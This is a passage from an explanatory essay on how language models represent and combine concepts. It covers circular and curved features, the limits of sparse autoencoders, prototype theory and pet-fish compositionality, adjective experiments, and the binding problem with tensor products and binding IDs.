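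A circle is useful to a model only if later layers depend on it. To test whether they do, the researchers asked models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, which can be answered by moving two steps around the circle.

| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

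GPT-2 had the circles but could hardly answer the questions, which shows again that forming a representation is different from using it.

In the other two models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the plane in which the days form a circle. They then moved the vector at a day such as "Monday" to the position for another day and replaced the part of the vector outside the plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a question about the other day.

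That result alone doesn't favour a circle over seven separate features, because moving a point round the circle also changes which of the seven is active. Two other tests are more informative. When the researchers tried points throughout the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, even at distances from the centre that never occur in normal use. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" also landed between Monday and Tuesday, although there is no separate word for that position.

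### Curved features

Later work found similar shapes for other quantities. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. If lines have 50 characters and the current one has 42, the word "tin" still fits but "aluminum" doesn't. Because the model receives only tokens, it has to keep count of the characters.

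A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a line, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe can succeed on a curve like this, just as t can be read exactly from the first entry of (t, t²). Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would take too many dimensions, and placing all the counts on a single line, which wouldn't keep them distinct enough.

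The model compares quantities by using attention heads to rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for line width at a certain offset. For instance, a head might respond strongly to a count of 40 and a width of 50, but not to a count of 50 and a width of 40. Cosines can't make this comparison because they are symmetric. Removing the six dimensions substantially harmed the model's predictions only where a new line was due, and replacing the count encoded in them with another changed where the model broke the line.

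Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for colour, temperature, age and days in Llama 3.1 8B. (A *manifold* is, roughly, a smooth curve or surface.) When they gradually moved an activation vector from one value to the next, the model's answers also changed smoothly. They build on *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), which attributes such shapes to regularities in text. For example, if how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the main patterns in the co-occurrence table are waves around the year. A matching sine and cosine then place the months on a circle.

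Curvature also makes it risky to steer a model in a straight line. If the days of the week lie on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from both Tuesday and Wednesday. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) makes the same point about a model's estimate of an average. A probe can read the estimate from nearby vectors, but the full set is strongly curved, so interventions need to follow the curve.

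### What each SAE can find

If features have different shapes, a tool designed for directions may miss some of them. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every SAE design favours concepts with a certain geometry, because the encoder determines the shape of the region in which a latent can be active. A standard latent is a weighted sum with a cut-off, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can match a concept exactly only if the concept is linearly separable from the others. SAEs that keep only the k strongest latents allow more flexible regions, but they use the same number of latents for a simple concept as for a complicated one.

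The researchers first trained SAEs on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored latents with F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on all of a cluster and nothing else. Standard latents reached 1 for a separable cluster but at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate from the rest, which is the same problem as with "lukewarm". In a second experiment, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The fixed-number SAEs rebuilt a cluster well only when k was larger than its number of dimensions.

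Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an SAE that measures an input's distance from learned prototypes and makes the strengths of the latents add up to 1. Its regions surround prototypes, similar to the regions in Gärdenfors's theory. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly. In an image model, its best latents matched the classes more closely than those of the other SAEs tested.

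These tests suit SpaDE because each point belonged to only one concept, a restriction Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. Text usually has many features at once, so the distance to a prototype depends on all of them. The argument also concerns single latents, but Engels and colleagues found their circles with ordinary SAEs by looking at groups of latents.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways a group of latents can represent a curve. A few latents can span the space containing the curve and all be used along its whole length, or each latent can cover one stretch, as the ten latents for character count do in Claude. The SAEs they examined mostly mixed the two, with many overlapping latents. This may be one reason SAEs trained from different starting points learn different latents, since two runs can divide the same curve at different places.

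### What remains of the linear hypothesis

Defenders of the LRH reply that a circle still lies in a flat plane. If c and s are two directions at right angles, a day at angle φ with strength r adds

(r cos φ)c + (r sin φ)s

to the activation vector. These are two ordinary terms of the LRH formula, provided that strengths may be negative. Engels and colleagues accept this. They call their features linear in the sense that they lie in a small linear subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. In their revised hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of a few irreducible features from a large set, each in its own low-dimensional subspace, with the subspaces nearly at right angles.

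The reply preserves addition but gives up the idea that each feature has its own line. With Monday at angle 0, the first term is 0.62r for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't distinguish them without the second. This is a problem for the assumption that people can interpret each direction in isolation. A weaker form of the one-direction view still holds, because Monday has a direction in the plane, but the network also uses that direction's relation to those of Sunday and Tuesday.

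Every set of vectors lies in some subspace, even if that subspace is the whole space, so the revised hypothesis is testable only if researchers say in advance how many dimensions a feature needs, and the number is small. Two dimensions for seven days and six for 150 character counts meet this standard reasonably well. The hypothesis would be in doubt if the number of dimensions kept growing with the number of values, or if many features that occur together shared the same few dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues mention one difficult case, "onion" features, whose meaning depends on a vector's length as well as its direction.

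The hypothesis also predicts that features combine by addition. Changing Monday to Thursday should shift the activation vector by the same amount in a recipe as in a football report, apart from differences in strength. A researcher could measure the shift in some texts and check whether it predicts the vectors in others. Bhalla and colleagues assume this in their theory but don't claim that it holds in real networks. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) measured how context moves the vectors of many words in two language models and found that no single direction dominates the shifts. That rules out the simplest case, in which context adds the same term to every word, but the revised LRH also allows a context to add different features to different words.

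## Combining concepts: pet fish and yellow shovels

If features combine by addition, a network should be able to build the vector for a new phrase from features it already has. People do something similar with concepts. They understand "yellow shovel" at once, even if they have never seen one. Fodor and his fellow philosopher Ernest Lepore turned this ability into an objection to prototypes in 1996:

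1. People can understand an unlimited number of new phrases. The concept a phrase expresses must therefore follow from the concepts its words express and the way the phrase arranges them. Philosophers call this *compositionality*.
2. If concepts are prototypes, the prototype for a phrase must follow in the same way from the prototypes for its words.
3. It doesn't. A typical pet is a furry animal such as a dog, and a typical fish is something like a cod. A typical pet fish is small and colourful and lives in a bowl.
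4. Concepts are therefore not prototypes.

Fodor also pointed out that many phrases have no prototype. Everyone understands "not a cat", but there is no typical thing that isn't a cat.

### Fuzzy sets

The pet fish problem is older than Fodor and Lepore's paper. Osherson and Smith (1981), in *On the adequacy of prototype theory as a theory of concepts*, combined prototypes with *fuzzy set theory*, in which a thing can belong to a category to any degree from 0 to 1. The usual fuzzy rule for "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values:

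membership in "A and B" = min(membership in A, membership in B)

If an object's score for a combined concept is the lower of its scores for the two parts, a guppy that scores 0.5 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish scores 0.5 as a pet fish. Under this rule nothing can be a better example of a combination than of either part, yet a guppy seems a better example of a pet fish than of either a pet or a fish. The rule also fails for contradictions. If membership in "not an apple" is 1 minus membership in "apple", a fruit that is an apple to degree 0.5 is also "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.5, when the degree should be 0.

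One reply is that Osherson and Smith treated typicality as if it were membership, though the ratings of odd numbers showed that the two differ. A guppy kept at home is fully a pet and fully a fish, so the rule correctly makes it fully a pet fish. This reply keeps the rule for membership but doesn't provide one for typicality.

Hampton then found that people's judgements of membership don't follow the rule either. In experiments he published in 1988, people tended to deny that chess is a sport but accept it as a "sport which is a game". He called this *overextension*, because the combined category includes things that one of its parts excludes. Chater, Lyon and Myers confirmed the effect in four experiments in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?* (1990). In earlier work, Hampton found that combinations also gain and lose attributes. People say that pet birds live in cages, an *emergent*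 attribute because it is true of neither pets nor birds in general. They don't say that pet birds migrate, although many birds do, so that attribute is *cancelled*.

### Rules for prototypes

Smith and Osherson went on to supply a better rule themselves. In 1988, with Lance Rips and Margaret Keane, they published the *selective modification model*, which covers phrases made of an adjective and a noun. A prototype in this model has several dimensions, such as colour and shape. Each dimension i has a weight Dᵢ, which reflects how useful it is for recognising the category, and a number of votes spread over its possible values. An adjective moves all the votes on its own dimension to the value it names, and increases that dimension's weight. Typicality then comes from Tversky's contrast model, applied to one dimension at a time. With his constants set to 1,

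typicality = the sum over dimensions of Dᵢ × (shared votes − votes only the prototype has − votes only the item has)

Suppose the prototype for "apple" has a colour weight of 1, with 25 votes for red and 5 for green, and a shape weight of 0.5, with 20 votes for round. Adding "red" to make "red apple" moves the 5 green votes to red and, say, doubles the colour weight. An actual apple has all 30 of its colour votes on its own colour.

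| Item | Typicality as "apple" | Typicality as "red apple" |
|---|---|---|
| red, round apple | 25 | 70 |
| green, round apple | −35 | −110 |

The red apple is now a better example of a red apple than of an apple, which the fuzzy rule made impossible.

Medin and Shoben (1988) showed in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* that an adjective can affect more than its own dimension, contrary to the model's assumption. People judge small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. "Wooden" therefore changes the expected size as well as the material, presumably because people know that wooden spoons are for cooking. An adjective's meaning can also depend on the noun. People think of grey as closer to white than to black in hair, but closer to black in clouds.

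Hampton's own model, the *composite prototype*, deals with pairs of nouns. It pools the attributes of both concepts and averages each attribute's importance across the two, except that it always keeps attributes necessary for either concept and drops those impossible for either. So a pet fish lives in water, although most pets don't, and isn't furry, although most pets are. Averaging also explains overextension. If chess scores 0.4 as a sport and 1 as a game, and the threshold is 0.5, chess doesn't count as a sport but does count as a "sport which is a game", because its average score is 0.7. To explain emergent attributes, Hampton appealed to memories of actual examples and to general knowledge.

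Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, blamed many of Osherson and Smith's problems on fuzzy logic rather than on prototypes. They instead considered every reasonable way of drawing a sharp boundary around "apple", and defined a thing's degree of membership as the share of these boundaries that include it. No boundary makes a thing both an apple and not an apple, so "an apple that is not an apple" has a membership of 0. But under this method, nothing can be a better striped apple than it is an apple, because any boundary that includes it as a striped apple also includes it as an apple. To deal with that, Kamp and Partee let the noun change the standard for the adjective, so that "striped" means striped by the standards of apples.

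Fodor and Lepore answered all such repairs by arguing that someone who understands "pet" and "fish" understands "pet fish", even without knowing that pet fish live in bowls. If people learn about the bowls from experience with pet fish, then the prototype of the phrase doesn't follow from the prototypes of its words. This seems right, but prototypes could still be one part of a concept. Laurence and Margolis propose that a concept is an atomic representation linked to several kinds of structure. The atoms could then combine by rule, while the linked prototypes account for typicality. Fodor himself needed prototypes for some purposes, and Hampton complained in a commentary on Fodor's book about concepts that the book doesn't explain where prototypes come from.

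### Adding features and adding words

The LRH does not require step 2. Its formula describes a vector as a sum, but includes no rule for deriving a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words. When a model reads "pet fish", its earlier layers can use anything the model has learned about pet fish, in any nonlinear way, to determine which features become active. If "lives in a bowl" is one of them, it is another term in the sum. On the one-direction view, "pet fish" might have its own direction. The missing rule for prototypes is therefore not an objection to the LRH on either view.

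Researchers often make the stronger assumption that a network's features for "yellow shovel" are those for "shovel" plus those for "yellow". This should be true if features correspond to the properties people would name, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. This *bag-of-features* account works for some phrases but not others.

| Phrase | Features of the noun | Features of the adjective | Does the sum describe the thing? |
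|---|---|---|---|
| yellow shovel | tool, for digging | yellow | yes |
| stone lion | lion-shaped, alive | made of stone | no, because it includes "alive" |

Adding the vectors gives the right result for "stone lion" if the vector for "stone" also contains "alive" at −1, which cancels the +1 from "lion". The total for "alive" in "stone bridge" is then −1, but a rule that sets negative readings to zero corrects that.

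No such change works for "fake". A fake gun is less dangerous than a gun, while a fake medicine is more dangerous than a medicine. Let r be the weights for reading "dangerous", and suppose that the vector for a phrase is the sum of the vectors for its two words. Then

reading for "fake gun" − reading for "gun" = r · fake

reading for "fake medicine" − reading for "medicine" = r · fake

The first difference has to be negative and the second positive, but they are the same number. No weighted sum can represent this because, as with exclusive-or, the effect of one part depends on the other.

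Linguists call adjectives such as "fake" *privative* because they seem to exclude a thing from the noun's category. According to *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025), most earlier work on building vectors for phrases left such adjectives out. A study that included a few tried adding the two words' vectors and multiplying the noun's vector by a matrix. A matrix avoids the problem because it can shift "gun" and "medicine" in opposite directions. A nonlinear unit that responds only when "fake" and "gun" occur together also avoids it. In both cases the resulting vector can still be a sum of feature directions, as the LRH requires, even though each word doesn't contribute a fixed amount.

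### Two hundred shovels

"Yellow shovel" should be the easy case, and Bolik and colleagues tested phrases like it in their second experiment. They compiled 200 chains by hand, each starting with a noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives, mostly for colour, size or condition. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which SAE latents were active at the noun. The *lost-latent rate* is the share of latents active on the bare noun that are no longer active when the adjectives are there:

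lost-latent rate = (latents active on "shovel" but not on "shovel" in "yellow shovel") / (latents active on "shovel")

If 60 latents are active on "shovel" and adding "yellow" turns off 24 of them, the rate is 40%. On the bag-of-features account, this rate should be close to zero.

In Gemma 3 270M, the rate was typically between 20% and 60%. In all the models tested, it rose by roughly 20 percentage points between the first adjective and the fifth. It was lower in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in deeper ones, even with only one adjective. Most of the change came with the first adjective. When Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the one before it in the chain, the largest loss of latents usually came between the bare noun and the phrase with one adjective.

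SAEs don't always cause these losses. Bolik and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial vectors that were sums of known feature directions. They compared the latents active for two features together with all those active for either feature alone. When the SAE had enough latents, the overlap between these sets was usually between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means the sets are identical. However, the artificial test vectors contained at most two features, and real ones probably contain many more.

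SAEs that keep only the k strongest latents can't pass this test, whatever the network does, because every new latent forces out an old one. Suppose k is 32, so that exactly 32 latents are active on "shovel", both alone and in "yellow shovel". If four latents for "yellow" become active, four of the original 32 have to switch off, a loss of 12.5%. Bolik and colleagues note this limitation, but their tests of GPT-2 use SAEs of this kind, so the GPT-2 losses are not evidence against the bag-of-features account.

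### Lost, weak or suppressed

A lost latent might have had its effect in an earlier layer. To check, Bolik and colleagues took the SAE for the layer where the loss occurred and applied it to the activation vectors from all earlier layers. They also looked at each latent's value before the SAE's cut-off. A clearly negative value suggests that something in the vector points away from the latent's direction, so the network may be suppressing the latent. A value near zero means only that the latent's direction is weak or absent.

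| Model | Lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer | Their values at the noun when lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (five sizes) | mostly a peak of 50–80% in the middle layers | mostly near zero |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 40% throughout | mostly near zero |
| GPT-2 Small | a peak of 50–80% in the middle layers | no clear pattern |
| Mistral 7B | about 80%, in the few layers with SAEs | almost all negative |

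In the Gemma models, the latents that had been active earlier had usually been active at the noun, not just at the adjective. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of them were near zero at the noun by the time they disappeared. So the typical lost latent in Gemma fades rather than being suppressed. Latents that had never been active followed no consistent pattern.

Mistral may look like an exception only because of its SAEs. They switch off any latent with a value of zero or below, and Bolik and colleagues counted only values down to −0.1 as near zero. The Gemma SAEs learn a positive cut-off for each latent, and values just under that cut-off also count as near zero. An inactive latent is therefore more likely to count as near zero in Gemma than in Mistral.

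Bolik and colleagues considered two explanations for the losses. The first is interference, which can push an active latent below its cut-off. They simulated this by adding up to 2,000 randomly chosen latent directions to the vector for a noun. In some of Gemma's early and middle layers, this produced losses about as large as the real ones, but only the real losses grew with depth. The second is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. If absorption were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs should lose far fewer latents than other types, but they don't. Lost latents were also slightly harder for a language model to describe than those that stayed active, though the two groups overlapped heavily.

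### Are people a fair comparison?

Bolik and colleagues describe their result as a mismatch with human judgements of conceptual change, but they didn't collect any such judgements for this experiment. They rely on the plausible assumption that being yellow doesn't make a shovel any less of a shovel. That is true of category membership, but research on prototypes gives several reasons to expect some attributes to change. In the selective modification model, "yellow" moves votes away from a shovel's usual colours, so a latent for "grey metal" should switch off, and "broken" should switch off even more latents.

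Adding an adjective also makes people less sure of a noun's other attributes. In a 2007 study by Fodor and three colleagues, people were less confident that baby ducks have webbed feet than that ducks do, and less confident still about baby Peruvian ducks. Fodor and his colleagues used this result to argue against the idea that phrases inherit their nouns' prototypes. The result also means that people's concept of a shovel may not pass the bag-of-features test perfectly.

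Some of the lost latents probably have nothing to do with shovels. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes directly after "a", and a latent might track that. Such a latent should switch off when "yellow" comes in between, which would fit the finding that the first adjective removes the most latents. The experiment could account for these latents by inserting a nearly meaningless word, as in "This is a certain shovel", and subtracting that loss from the loss for "yellow". As in the typicality experiment, it would also help to weight latents by strength.

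Even so, a loss of up to 60% is a serious problem if one treats an active set as a list of a thing's properties. A search for mentions of shovels that relied on a fixed set of latents would fail just because adjectives change which latents are active. The LRH formula is consistent with this loss because it allows the same word to have different features in different sentences, but it makes no prediction here unless researchers specify in advance which features an adjective should leave unchanged.

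### Peeled apples

Language models can answer questions about phrases regardless of how their internal states represent them. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCPT, a benchmark that tests how well models handle the effects Hampton described. It contains 12,315 combinations of a phrase, a property and a label. Of these, 2,501 are labelled emergent, such as "white" for "peeled apple", and 1,613 are labelled cancelled, such as "crisp" for "rotten apple". The other 8,201 are labelled component, which means that one of the parts already has the property.

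In two tasks, models had to name an emergent or a cancelled property of a phrase. In a third, they received a noun and a property and had to complete the phrase so that the property emerged. For "apple" and "rare", a good answer is "blue apple". GPT-4o rated how strongly the property applied to the whole phrase and to each part. The emergence score is the phrase's rating minus the higher of the parts' ratings, or zero if the result is negative. If "white" gets 90 for "peeled apple", 20 for "apple" and 10 for "peeled", its emergence score is 70. The cancellation score reverses the subtraction.

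| Task | Six models | People | Answers in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| name an emergent property | 40–44 | 49 | 58 |
| name a cancelled property | 50–68 | 59 | 70 |
| complete a phrase so that a property emerges | 20–33 | 38 | 60 |

The models did worst at inventing phrases. They often chose a modifier that already had the property, so no new property emerged. OpenAI's o1 did best on that task and also beat people at naming cancelled properties. All six models date from 2024, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The human scores come from five students, and Song and colleagues used the best answer when several students had done the same item. Human judges who rated 30 items also ranked people above GPT-4o, given a plain prompt, on all three tasks.

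GPT-4o also had to choose the right label for a given phrase and property. It was correct 56% of the time, compared with 81% for people. It strongly favoured the label "emergent", which it gave to 90% of the emergent properties but also to 60% of the component properties. It seems to have picked out the properties of each phrase without distinguishing the component ones from the emergent ones. The labels are open to dispute, because annotators agreed only moderately about them.

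Privative adjectives raise a different question, such as whether a fake leg is a leg. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, found that models extend such judgements to unfamiliar pairs of words, but don't reproduce the full spread of human answers. In one case, Llama 3 70B generated a context about an amputee delighted with her new, custom-made fake leg, but still rated a fake leg as "probably not" a leg. People might well disagree about this case.

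### Answers and internal states

Correct answers don't show how a model's vectors combine, and a model can answer wrongly even when its vectors contain the needed information. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared answers and vectors directly in 12 models from four families. One task was to decide whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested. Another tested inferences like the one from "small elephant" to "small animal", which fails even though every elephant is an animal. The third used compounds such as "trenchcoat", which names a kind of coat, and "turncoat", which doesn't.

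The answers varied widely. On the first task, Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100 before training to follow instructions and 18 after it. Linear probes on the models' internal states gave much steadier results on the first two tasks and did better than chance in every family. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably encode the relevant information, but their answers don't reliably reflect it.

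However, the answer scores may be misleading. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on the elephant task, which is the score for giving the same answer to every question when half the correct answers are "yes". On the first task, three models from different families scored exactly 78.49, probably for the same reason. A high score on the first task may therefore reflect a tendency to give an answer that happens to be correct often, and a drop after further training may partly reflect a change in that tendency.

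Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show that the models use the information the probes detect. A probe that predicts whether "small elephant" implies "small animal" also doesn't show how the vector for "small elephant" relates to those for "small" and "elephant". The network might have computed the answer without adding any vectors together. This experiment is therefore evidence about what the vectors contain, while Bolik and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing how they combine.

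### Predicting errors from angles

Researchers can also connect internal states with answers by predicting from the states which combinations the model will get wrong. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Adversarial Concept Search*, using only the vectors for the separate parts. They propose that parts whose vectors point in similar directions interfere with each other, so the model is more likely to fail when it has to use both.

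This is consistent with the earlier discussion of superposition. When two features have similar directions, a probe can read one of them perfectly only if the vectors contain no noise. If the directions are θ degrees apart, the weights that read one and ignore the other have length 1/sin θ, and they magnify any noise by the same factor. That factor is 1 at 90 degrees, 2 at 30 degrees, and nearly 6 at 10 degrees.

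To measure the risk, Lu and colleagues take each of the directions for the parts of a combination, add up its absolute cosines with the others, and divide by the total number of directions. The largest result is the combination's *compositional interference*. For two directions, it is half their absolute cosine, so it is 0 at right angles and 0.25 at 60 degrees.

They first tested it on small transformers that carry out commands such as "jump twice". Each model was trained on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. Commands with more interference had more errors, except where a model got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

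The main test used two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. Lu and colleagues took one vector from the question of who wrote *1984* and another from the question of when George Orwell was born. From each, they subtracted the average vector for similar questions, because the general type of question otherwise dominated the angles between vectors. They kept only cases where the model could answer both simple questions, so any error had to come from combining them. When they grouped the combined questions by interference, accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B fell steadily as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855. Two larger models gave similar results. A correlation between group averages is usually much stronger than one between single questions, but interference also identified individual errors better than the baseline did.

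A third test combined facts with languages. Lu and colleagues compared the vector for a question in English with the main directions in text from another language, and used the comparison to predict whether the model would answer correctly in that language. The predictions worked for every language tested in Llama 3.2 3B, but not for Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B. They suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may store facts directly in Chinese rather than combining facts with the language.

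These results support the idea that the geometry of the parts matters for the whole. They are less direct evidence about features, because Lu and colleagues used whole activation vectors as stand-ins for feature directions in the two-step questions. Two simple questions with similar vectors may also be hard to chain for other reasons, such as the model confusing their answers when both are about the same kind of fact. A stronger test would change only the angle between two directions inside a language model. The study also didn't include phrases like "yellow shovel". Applying Lu and colleagues' measure to Bolik and colleagues' 200 chains would show whether the adjectives closest in direction to a noun also turn off most of its latents.

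## Relations between features: what a list leaves out

A yellow shovel is a single object, but many descriptions involve several things. "A red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" mention the same colours and shapes. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" use the same three words. A list of attributes can't distinguish the members of either pair, because only the arrangement differs. This is the *binding problem*, in which a system has to record which colour goes with which shape, as well as which colours and shapes are present.

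Suppose the four entries of a vector stand for red, blue, square and circle. Adding the features of each scene gives

red + square + blue + circle = (1, 1, 1, 1)

blue + square + red + circle = (1, 1, 1, 1)

Other directions would not help, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The vectors here are identical, so no later computation on them can recover the difference. Exclusive-or was a milder problem because the items had different vectors, which a nonlinear step could separate.

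### Frames and alignment

Some psychologists responded by giving concepts more structure. In 1992 Lawrence Barsalou described them as *frames*, which consist of slots, values and constraints. (Barsalou called the slots "attributes", but they are closer to dimensions such as colour than to entries such as "has wings".) A frame for "car" has slots for the engine and the fuel. The fuel slot might contain "petrol" or "diesel", and a constraint requires the fuel to suit the engine. A value can be another frame, so the engine can have its own slot for the number of cylinders. In a frame for the two shapes, each object has its own colour slot, so red belongs to the square. A constraint can also link the material "wood" to a large size, which accounts for Medin and Shoben's wooden spoons.

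According to Dedre Gentner's theory of *structural alignment*, people compare structured descriptions by matching their parts so that the same relations hold between the matched parts. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system matches the electrons with the planets and the nucleus with the sun, because electrons go round the nucleus as planets go round the sun. The sun's heat and colour don't affect the match.

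In 1993 Arthur Markman and Gentner tested whether ordinary judgements of similarity involve this kind of matching. They showed people one picture of a man giving food to a woman and another of a woman feeding a squirrel, then pointed to the first woman and asked what went with her in the second picture. The other woman looks more like her, but the squirrel is also being fed. People who had just rated how similar the pictures were chose the squirrel more often than people who hadn't, so making the comparison seems to have drawn them towards shared relations. Robert Goldstone found in 1994 that a shared attribute raises similarity more when it belongs to parts that correspond. The overlap measure that Bolik and colleagues used doesn't depend on which parts share an attribute. If the active latents stand only for colours and shapes, a red square and a blue circle overlap perfectly with a blue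 square and a red circle.

### Dogs chase cats

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned the problem into an argument against neural networks as models of the mind. With an example from Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, it runs as follows:

1. Thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs".
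2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. A network that represents a thought by switching on units for "dog", "chase" and "cat" has the parts but not the arrangement.
4. Units for "dog as chaser" and "cat as chased" would distinguish the thoughts. But a network could have these units and lack the ones for "cat as chaser" and "dog as chased".
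5. A network therefore either leaves systematicity unexplained or implements a system of symbols, in which case the symbols do the explaining.

Units for roles are also ambiguous when two thoughts occur together. If John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary, then "John as lover", "Bill as lover", "Sally as loved" and "Mary as loved" are all active, but they don't specify which man loves which woman.

According to Griffiths and colleagues, critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn mostly replied that specialised networks can be more systematic than the two had claimed, or that people are less so. Later work found that new architectures alone didn't solve the problem, even with perfectly systematic training data. Large language models do much better and can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Models that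 handle images, though, sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. The success of large language models weakens the claim that networks can't be systematic, but we can't tell from good behaviour how a network stores the arrangement of features.

### Multiplying roles and fillers

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a way to store such relations in a vector. Each sentence has *roles*, such as the biter and the bitten, and *fillers*, such as the dog and the man, all represented as vectors. Multiplying every entry of a filler by every entry of its role binds the two. This operation is the *tensor product*, written ⊗. The vector for the sentence is the sum of its bound pairs.

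Let dog be (1, 2), man (3, 1), biter (1, 0) and bitten (1, 1). Then dog ⊗ biter is (1×1, 1×0, 2×1, 2×0), or (1, 0, 2, 0).

| Sentence | Biter pair | Bitten pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 3, 1) |
| man bites dog | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (4, 1, 3, 2) |

The sums now differ, and weighted sums of their entries recover the fillers. Subtracting the second entry from the first and the fourth from the third gives the biter's vector. For the first sentence, this is (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), the dog, and for the second, it is (4 − 1, 3 − 2) = (3, 1), the man. The method works whenever no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

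This representation satisfies the LRH formula because it is a sum of directions, one for each pair. The multiplication happens earlier, when the network constructs the pair. However, the LRH must drop the claim that "dog" contributes the same direction in every role. It also needs many more features, because 50,000 words in 20 roles make a million pairs.

Tensor products specify all million directions with only 50,020 vectors, one for each word and one for each role. They also answer step 4 of the argument, because a network that has vectors for "cat" and "chaser" can multiply them to form "cat as chaser", even if its training data never included a cat chasing anything. The LRH alone doesn't guarantee this, since it also allows a million unrelated directions. It is therefore compatible with the difference between the two sentences but doesn't explain why a network that can represent one can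 represent the other.

John and Sally must be assigned more specific roles, such as "lover in the first clause", and nesting clauses inside clauses takes many more dimensions. If filler vectors have 100 entries and role vectors have 10, one level of roles takes 1,000 dimensions and three levels take 100,000.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product aren't present in the vector, so they can't cause anything. Researchers can now test something close to this by changing one bound pair inside a network and checking whether the output changes accordingly. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted tensor products, followed by a linear map, to the internal states of several kinds of network. The simplest were small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six items. When they replaced these networks'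 internal states with the fitted versions, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time.

They then used sentences such as "the linguist will see the student". The fit explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models' sentence vectors, and over 60% in three language models' vectors at the full stop. They also calculated how the vectors should change if the subject changed from "actor" to "linguist". Editing the language models' vectors this way had almost exactly the same effect on the answers as copying in real vectors from the other sentence.

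These results are good evidence that the bound pairs matter, but weaker evidence for multiplication. The sentences had a fixed form, with 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs, which makes 159 pairs. SAEs trained to have one latent per pair explained 98% of the variance on average, compared with 96% for SAEs built from the tensor products, so a plain list of pairs describes these vectors at least as well. Better evidence for multiplication is that the fit also worked for pairs Zhang and McCoy had left out of training, which could not be predicted from a list of unrelated directions.

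### Matching labels

A transformer has a separate vector at every position, so it doesn't have to fit a whole scene into one. After reading "The square is red. The circle is blue", it can store "square" with "red" at one position and "circle" with "blue" at another, and attention can retrieve either pair.

In longer texts, an entity and its attribute may be several words apart. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts that say Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a matching label, or *binding ID*, to the two members of each pair:

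| Position | Contents of the vector |
|---|---|
| Alice | Alice + first person label |
| France | France + first country label |
| Bob | Bob + second person label |
| Thailand | Thailand + second country label |

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches his. If this is right, swapping the two country labels should make it answer "Paris" for Bob. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over many texts, then added it at one country and subtracted it at the other. In LLaMA 30B, accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. When they swapped the labels of both the people and the countries, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. The same changes with random vectors had almost no effect.

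This mechanism solves the binding problem using only addition. Each vector is a sum of features, and two vectors are related when their labels match. But the model must still use attention to compare the labels.

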